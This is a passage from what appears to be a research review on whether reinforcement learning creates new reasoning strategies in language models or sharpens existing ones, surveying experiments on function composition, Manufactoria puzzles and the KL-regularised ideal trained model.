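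The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could simplify gate by gate within the limit. It rarely solved circuits that required it to save one to four steps, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required saving one step, 20 that required two, 6 that required three and 4 that required four. A program checked every step of these solutions and found no invalid ones. Each solution used at least one macro.

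The table lists the macros the researchers looked for. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.

| Macro | Did the training circuits require it? | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
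| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned more than a list of strings, since it applied the macros to new variables and extended them to a case that training never required. But that case works like the two it had practised, because in all three the model can remove a part of the circuit that has a constant value. The model never used the last macro, which depends on a different idea. Training also started from a fine-tuned model rather than a base model, and its pretraining data probably covered Boolean algebra, even if the meaningless gate names made that knowledge harder to use.

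### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that has learned two functions separately can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each function separately. The model had access to the definitions while generating solutions, but the researchers removed them from the training text so that it had to learn what each name meant.

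In the next stage, the researchers gave the model only the functions' names. One version practised single functions and another practised pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The researchers tested both on functions that had not appeared in this stage, nested up to eight deep. They also trained a version on the same pairs with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token prediction on the model's own correct solutions.

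| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four functions from about 1% to 15%, though the model had never practised more than two. For one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But for five functions, the lead widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

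Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this kind of learning because they used benchmarks that base models could already mostly solve, so training did little to encourage new strategies. This explanation is plausible for school mathematics but less convincing for the 2024 AIME, where Yue and colleagues' RLVR model solved none of the problems that its base model had missed. Unsolved problems may be necessary for reinforcement learning to build new strategies, but they aren't sufficient.

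The ability to combine functions carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a player has to reach a target number using a few given numbers and basic arithmetic. A model that had practised this arithmetic solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned to nest string functions but had never practised the arithmetic failed completely.

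Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the mistakes on problems with three nested functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and handled only one function, and more than a third misunderstood how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, no answer ignored the nesting, and most failures were errors in an individual function.

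Reinforcement learning on pairs may also have improved the model by partly restoring a tendency that earlier fine-tuning had suppressed. Llama 3.1's pretraining data must have included enormous numbers of nested function calls in computer code. The first stage of the experiment then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a related criticism, that composition in a large pretrained model is hard to separate from patterns the model already had, which is one reason they trained a model from scratch.

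### When composition fails

Other experiments have found less composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed at problems that required two together. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training gave the models no reason to combine skills. Consistent with this, their own model failed when it practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that practising single skills may not be enough, and that practising combined tasks improves the single skills too.

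In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system, then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems, each depending on the answer to the one before. The model improved greatly if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but didn't improve at all if it had included only separate problems. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to combine steps but did not create it.

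The difficulty of the first training tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with tasks involving two functions, which their model sometimes got right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three problems, which may have earned their model almost no reward. The models also differed in size.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tested composition in larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, by linking existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on linked pairs rather than separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in the smallest model and from 58% to 78% in the largest. Practising composition therefore helps models of this size too. However, the models trained on separate problems already solved many of the chains, so the experiment provides little evidence about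 strategies that a model almost never produces.

### Getting past zero reward

If every attempt at a problem fails, RLVR has nothing to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way around this using a puzzle based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. Robots arrive carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player designs a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing factories, so models can't have seen solutions in it during pretraining. The prompt explained the language in full.

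In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. When Sun and colleagues rewarded it only for programs that passed every test, it made no progress.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but the score levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the finished model solved the whole test set. The researchers call this "grokking", which is when a model appears to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly learns the general rule.

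So reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve problems it had never fully solved in 12,800 attempts. The new ability built on partial successes, which pass@k does not count. Progress depended on a reward that gave credit for them, and even that reward was not always enough. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution.

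Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Two copies of the same model first practised some basic puzzles. One then practised recognizing patterns in the tape, while the other practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. These two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. The copy that had practised patterns went on to master the target puzzles almost completely, while the other copy's success rate stayed low.

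Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised six features separately, such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. Afterwards it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined these features, compared with almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are unusually easy to combine, because a programmer can often put two working pieces of code together without a new idea. The model's success rate stayed near 0% on problems that needed a new idea, such as recognizing starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

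### When better steps are enough

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler account, in which training improves only the individual steps and the new ability results from multiplying their success rates. If a problem needs five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, it solves the problem in 0.3⁵ or about 0.24% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, a little more than double, the model solves the problem in 0.7⁵ or about 17% of attempts, which is about 70 times as often.

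Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine and another on knitting instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

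But failing 128 times in a row is weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model. At the 0.24% success rate in the five-step example, a model has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. By the standard Yue and colleagues used for their hardest benchmarks, the base model could already solve that problem. The argument is stronger for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would solve a ten-step problem about six times in a million, too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to reveal.

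Practice on single steps improves full solutions only if the model already tends to put the steps together, which probably explains why it was enough here but failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The algebra problems repeat one kind of operation along an expression, and a language model already tends to work through an expression in order. Yuan and colleagues' model usually ignored all but one function, so making it better at single functions could not help much.

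The training also made Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some single operations they had previously performed well, while Qwen models mostly avoided this. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so it can sacrifice one skill to improve others.

### The objection that pretraining supplied all the parts

Every new strategy in these experiments consists of parts the model had before reinforcement learning. The grammar model knew the contraction rules, Llama knew the string functions, and the Manufactoria model could write programs that passed some tests. A defender of the reweighting view can therefore argue that training has only made certain sequences of familiar steps more likely.

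The experiments themselves support much of this. Yuan and colleagues' model could not transfer its skill to Countdown without knowing the arithmetic, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' models developed shortcuts only if pretraining had included long enough runs of contractions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw reinforcement learning invent a method. They taught some models to solve problems only by working forwards, then tested them on problems that are much easier to solve backwards. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on those problems from 10.7% to 11.0%, when random guessing would score about 9%. Models that had seen both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem, and their overall accuracy rose from 47% to 96%.

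In these experiments, at least, pretraining limited what reinforcement learning could build. If an essential part of a dangerous capability appears late in pretraining, reinforcement learning alone will probably not unlock the full capability much before then.

But the objection doesn't show that researchers can learn what post-training will make reliable by giving the base model many attempts at the complete task. That claim matters most for predicting which capability comes first. In the grammar experiment, the base model failed in 1,024 attempts at problems that the trained model solved within 16. In the Manufactoria experiment, 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles gave no sign that the model would later master that family of puzzles completely. In this report's terms, a model can reach its elicited threshold for a task before its latent threshold, even without a stronger model to learn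 from.

The base model probably gave each new macro some tiny probability, so reinforcement learning could be called reweighting, but that description rules out almost nothing. Every computer program is made of instructions the computer could already carry out, yet a list of those instructions doesn't reveal which programs people will write. Similarly, knowing a base model's parts helps rule capabilities out, but it helps much less in predicting which of the many possible combinations training will produce.

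The order in which combinations appear may also depend on the tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model mastered calculations that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations before it mastered long, lopsided ones. This suggests that a list of basic skills would predict the order poorly, because the same arithmetic operations became useful at different times depending on how the solution combined them. It doesn't show that training reversed an order set by pretraining, since a base model might find the solutions in the same order.

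### Can small experiments speak for large training runs?

Most of these experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on one narrow kind of problem. Whether the results apply to the most capable models depends partly on how much reinforcement learning those models receive, and developers publish little about this.

Reported spending on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, has risen relative to pretraining. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining its base model, and the company later gave another model a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2025 report from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

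Cursor, a company that makes coding software, reports a much higher figure. It says 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The additional training included continued pretraining on a large collection of code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The share for reinforcement learning alone is therefore smaller, because the 85% includes training that could supply new parts as well as training that joins them together.

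The best public account of OpenAI's training comes from outside the company. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training and additional reinforcement learning. If so, post-training can greatly improve a model without new pretraining. But researchers would also need to know what the base model could do with many attempts to tell whether reinforcement learning built new strategies or made existing ones more frequent.

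Larger compute budgets don't necessarily produce more new strategies either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. More reinforcement learning kept improving pass@1, but in larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. That looks like sharpening, although 16 attempts are too few to show the limits of a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. Ord had argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer outputs useful, and that matching the gain from 100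 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

The small experiments can show that reinforcement learning sometimes builds a strategy that heavy sampling of the starting model would miss, but not how often this happens in a large training run. It may happen more often there, because a large model has more parts to combine and its developers can train it for longer and with more detailed rewards. However, Sun and colleagues' model trained for hundreds of steps on a single family of puzzles before it made visible progress. They point out that in a large mixture of problems each hard case comes up less often, so the rare successes that start the learning become even rarer. A developer that concentrates its training on one kind of task, as Cursor does with programming, is closer to the conditions in which these experiments found new strategies than one that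 spreads the same compute over many kinds.

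## The case that the answer depends on what the base model already has

According to the third position, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model already solves the task and whether it has mastered the skills involved. In the leading experiments for the first two positions, Yue and colleagues found sharpening on problems that their base models could mostly solve with enough attempts, while Sun and colleagues found expansion on puzzles that their model had never solved. By this account, both groups were right about the models they studied.

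### Two measurements to take before training

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities can only be answered for a specific base model and task. Qu proposes measuring two things before training starts. Full-solution support is how readily the base model produces a complete correct solution, measured as pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each step of a solution when a tester supplies the work so far and names the operation to perform. Qu scores coverage by the weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution. If a model performs four steps correctly 99%, 95%, 90% and 20% of the time, its coverage is 20%.

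| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What Qu expects from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach of sampling | Mastered | pass@1 rises, with little change at large k |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Mastered | Both rise if some attempts earn a reward; otherwise nothing changes |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | Little progress until other training supplies the skill |

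A model might also solve a task while failing tests of the task's parts. Qu treats this as a warning that the tests are faulty, the model solves the task in a different way, or it has memorized answers.

### Mastering the parts is not enough

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order to 41852 gives 18524 and then 48524. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program checked every intermediate string.

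Qu used supervised fine-tuning to give three small models different starting points. Qu trained some versions on only the first operation ("rotation") and others on both, then trained some on 100 or 300 examples of the two operations mixed together. Qu gave each version 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, then trained it with the same reinforcement learning procedure three times. The table shows average pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

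| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
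| Both, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models that had practised both operations performed each one almost perfectly but never combined them correctly in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning made no difference, but a hundred mixed examples were enough to change this. Similarly, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model learned to extend chains of problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included short chains.

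Gemma is the exception. It also failed all 9,600 attempts, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found in its training logs that, before training, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, a sample of 150 would contain no solvable problem about 64% of the time, so the test was too small to show what the model could do. Qu does not give the same count for the Qwen models, so they may have failed because they had no successes at all or because they had slightly fewer than Gemma.

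The second measurement, which tests component skills separately, missed a skill in the versions that had practised only rotation and then seen 300 mixed examples. These versions almost never performed the other operation correctly when Qu tested it alone, but they did use it within some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions much more common. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

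### The free-energy argument

Li and Liu had proposed a similar division in May 2026, based on mathematics rather than experiments. They start from a common goal for reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. If the base model writes a response y with probability p(y), and the response earns reward R(y), the ideal trained model writes it with probability q(y) proportional to p(y) × exp(R(y)/β). Physicists use an equation of the same form to calculate the probabilities of a system's states from their energies, so Li and Liu call their approach a free-energy perspective.

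For two responses a and b, it follows that

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and is 1,000 times less likely than a common wrong answer, which earns 0. With β = 0.2, training makes the correct answer about 148 times more likely relative to the wrong one, which still leaves it less likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the correct answer becomes 22 times more likely than the wrong one. A small change in the training settings can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability, although the base model could already write the answer.

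Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the base model already behaves as desired under ordinary sampling, and training makes this more consistent. In "tail reweighting", the behaviour is rare but appears with more attempts. In "barrier-crossing discovery", the model would have to complete a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so it needs help such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress. In the "unsupported" regime, the behaviour has no probability under the base model, and training has to add new information.

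Qu's amplification regime covers the first two of these, while the composition-limited and acquisition-limited regimes roughly correspond to barrier-crossing and unsupported behaviour. But the two schemes can classify the same model differently. Gemma was composition-limited by Qu's measurements, though Li and Liu would probably call its improvement tail reweighting, since it did produce complete solutions when it attempted enough problems.

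The formula is proven, given the stated goal. The regimes are definitions. Li and Liu argue, but do not test, that many large gains come from tail reweighting. They also say there is no single correct way to estimate accessible support.

The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may never reach. For example, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) uses a β of 0.001. At that value, the formula would let a correct answer overtake a wrong one that was 10^434 times more likely. In practice, a model can't learn from an answer it never samples, so the number of attempts is a much tighter limit than the penalty.

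Li and Liu also argue that the source of the training examples matters more than whether the method is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They say a fair comparison would test reinforcement learning against fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, as selected by a checker. Abdulsalam et al. and Yuan et al. both ran that comparison, and reinforcement learning did much better. The method can therefore matter even when both methods use the model's own attempts. Li and Liu accept that the details of optimization affect results, but they treat this as a separate question.

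### Gains at the edge of competence

The clearest evidence for the third position comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem describes the numbers of animals in several zoos and asks for one of those numbers. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations its solution required. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

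Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 problems from a different difficulty range.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it was applied to. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning had included. Reward soon stopped rising for copies trained on the easiest or hardest range. The same base model and algorithm therefore produced sharpening on some problems and expansion on others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement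 learning adds new ability only at the "edge of competence", where a model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They suggest that Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming that pretraining had already covered well, while Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested tasks it had barely covered.

They also varied what pretraining contained. In one experiment, the models saw zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations. When school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed on them, but 1% was enough for it to succeed even on the hardest ones. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough for considerable transfer because the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, so 1% is not a general threshold.

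In a third experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the 2-to-10 range. A larger share always produced a better final model, but reinforcement learning contributed most when the share was about 20%, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning had too little to build on when the share was near zero, and less room to improve the model when the share was large.

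Developers can also change the starting point after pretraining. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on narrower data chosen to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But with larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems.

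### Reinforcement learning partway through pretraining

Bansal and colleagues studied how the starting point changes over a single pretraining run. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned others on worked solutions, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards.

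Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. The base checkpoint had eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained model had none, so confusion about the format is unlikely to be the only reason for the base model's low score. By 10 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, even though the directly trained model had never seen a worked solution.

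The 18% comes from a favourable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) failed to improve. At 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one had almost identical reward curves on the training problems, but the failed run barely improved its pass@1 on GSM8K, and its pass@32 fell. Whether a model acquires an ability can therefore depend on chance around the point where reinforcement learning first becomes useful, so the elicited threshold is a range.

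Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so reinforcement learning only refined them, and that sharpening is therefore largely a side effect of fine-tuning.

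That explanation does not fit all the evidence. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to base models and still found sharpening. One reason may be that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while some of Yue and colleagues' base models caught up only after more. Another may be that the Qwen2.5 base models had seen many worked solutions during pretraining, which could have the same effect as fine-tuning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue note that researchers have attributed Qwen models' strong response to reinforcement learning to a mid-training stage with similar material. If so, the result depends on whether the model has already seen such solutions, not on which stage of training supplied them.

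On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well than the usual sequence. The researchers tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, started with higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining made the gains much larger. This increased pretraining compute by only about 20%, while the larger model needed about four times as much compute as the original. However, the added data included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so the model had trained on material close to the test.

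These results cover only mathematics, in models with at most 4 billion parameters, pretrained on at most 60 billion tokens that contained more mathematics than usual. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

### A few solutions from a teacher

If reinforcement learning works only where a model sometimes succeeds, a developer could supply a few successes and then apply reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem, with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. They then had a stronger model write solutions to problems that the original model solved rarely or never.

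Each round began with fine-tuning on 20 to 43 of these solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, usually on a mixture that included problems the model could sometimes solve, so that some attempts would earn a reward. After three rounds, each model had been fine-tuned on 60 to 103 of the teacher's solutions.

The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The number of test problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts, summed over the five models, fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of those 538 problems but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before training. However, ordinary RLVR gave Qwen3-8B a higher pass@256 than the method did on two of the three benchmarks.

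Part of this improvement probably comes from baseline scores that were too low. At least three of the five "base" models had already been through post-training, including DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. Cai and colleagues measured this model's pass@1, before training it further, at 0% on the 2024 AIME and 15.2% on MATH500. Yet BME AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1* lists 86.0% for it on the same AIME, and Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* gives 93.2% on MATH500. Something in the test set-up, such as a tight limit on answer length, must have hidden most of what the model could do, so many of its "unsolved" problems were well within its ability.

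Qwen2.5-7B is a better test because it is a base model. Its pass@256 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 26.7% to 45.6% on the 2025 AIME. But here too the starting figure is low. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a base model of the same size and family solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (77%) with up to 1,024 attempts. The paper also gives conflicting pass@1 figures for some trained models, including both 63.9% and 46.1% for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, although its pass@256 figures are consistent.

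It is unclear whether the teacher supplied new information or only brought out what the models already had. The solutions came from outside, and in some cases the model had failed to find one in 256 attempts. In Li and Liu's terms, fine-tuning on such solutions could create a capability. But about a hundred solutions can't contain much of the mathematics needed for hundreds of different competition problems. The prompt also told the teacher to check its work halfway through, try a second method and confirm that the reasoning was consistent. A model could learn those habits from a few examples and apply them to mathematics it had learned in pretraining. In that case, most of the gain would be elicitation.

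Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the teacher's solutions and another on the model's own rare successes, rewritten in the same style. If both improved equally, the teacher's mathematics would not have mattered. Cai and colleagues did not run this experiment or test the models after fine-tuning alone, so their results can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a more formal way to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches something new from fine-tuning that brings out a latent ability.

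Under either explanation, pass@256 underestimated what the models could do after a little outside help. Anyone with access to a stronger model can get that help cheaply.

### Prediction or hindsight?

The third position fits the earlier results well, but researchers devised it after seeing many of them. It is useful for forecasting only if they can use it to predict the effects of training from measurements made before training starts.

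Qu's table allows a small test of two rules for predicting when reinforcement learning helps. The first is that it helps only if the model has solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts. This is right for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and fine-tuning, with Gemma as the exception. The second is that it helps only if the model has mastered both component operations, which is right for 13. So occasional complete successes were the better predictor, at least for two operations on strings of digits.

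Measuring support on the training problems might have revealed the exception in advance. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) measures it by sampling 64 responses to each of 1,024 training problems before reinforcement learning begins.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) adds evidence from larger experiments, which used more than a million GPU hours to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It finds that a model's score after fine-tuning, the usual guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning, can be misleading. Pass@k at large k and the model's prediction error on unseen reasoning examples were much better guides. This work is also limited to mathematics, and its measurements were taken after fine-tuning, so it shows more about predicting the last stage of training than about what pretraining had settled.

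Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. But both figures tend to rise as pretraining continues, so almost any measure of pretraining progress would show the same pattern. A harder test is to predict how much a model will improve on each problem. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the best measurements of the base model predict this only modestly well.

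Knowing the base model's state is also not enough to predict what training will unlock. Sun and colleagues' model failed when trained without partial credit but succeeded with it, and a rule based on complete solutions would have predicted failure in both cases. Qu allows for this by saying that the boundaries between regimes depend on the training algorithm, the number of attempts and the checker. This makes the position more accurate but harder to use, because a forecaster has to know both what the model can do now and how someone will train it.

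It also makes the position easy to defend after the fact. Its defenders can explain an unexpected success by saying that the base model had rare solutions nobody had sampled, and a failure by saying that the solutions were too rare. Researchers would have to fix the number of attempts and the dividing lines between regimes before training to rule out such explanations. Qu recommends this but has no principled way to choose the dividing lines.

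Real tasks are also harder to divide into steps. Qu knew exactly which two operations each problem required, but there is no agreed list of the skills involved in finding and exploiting a software flaw. Two testers who divided that task differently could get different scores for its weakest step, and so place the same model in different regimes. Counting complete solutions avoids this problem, but it can miss abilities that a model would gain from a short training run, as it did with Gemma.

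## What each view implies for the gap between two capabilities

Even if post-training only reweights what a base model can already do, it can change the size of the gap between two capabilities. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning that is simple enough to solve exactly, a task that was harder before training is still harder afterwards, but not necessarily by a similar amount.

### The ideal case

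Li and Liu's formula for the ideal trained model follows from a goal that can be written out in full: a high reward, less a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For one prompt, training then looks for the probabilities π(y) of each response y that maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

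where R is the reward, π₀ is the base model and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and the result is

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + c,

where c is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides gives Li and Liu's formula: the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(R(y)/β).

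If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this becomes a rule about success rates. Training multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of every wrong one alone. A base model that succeeds with probability p has odds of success of p/(1 − p), and training multiplies those odds by the same factor. If q is the success rate after training, then

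log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

The log-odds of success, the logarithm of the odds, is zero at a 50% success rate, negative below it and positive above it. In the ideal case, training raises the log-odds of success on every task by 1/β, however hard the task.

The table illustrates this with two invented tasks, which the base model solves 2% and 0.01% of the time.

| | Easier task | Harder task | Difference |
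|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.01% | 2 points |
| After training, 1/β = 6 | 89% | 4% | 85 points |
| After training, 1/β = 12 | 99.97% | 94% | 6 points |

The easier task stays ahead throughout, because adding the same number to both log-odds can't change which is larger. But the difference in success rates first grows more than fortyfold and then nearly disappears. The same rule can therefore make post-training appear to widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether someone sees only the middle row or only the last.

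Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, solves the formula for the 1/β needed to reach a chosen success rate. For a target of 90%, the easier task needs about 6.1 and the harder one about 11.4. Dymetman also points out that some developers drop the penalty. Every model that always succeeds then earns the same score, so the ideal end point is 100% success on every task with any correct response to find, with no gap between tasks. Success rates in such a run differ only because training stops before that point or because the model never samples a success.

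### From success rates to amounts of pretraining

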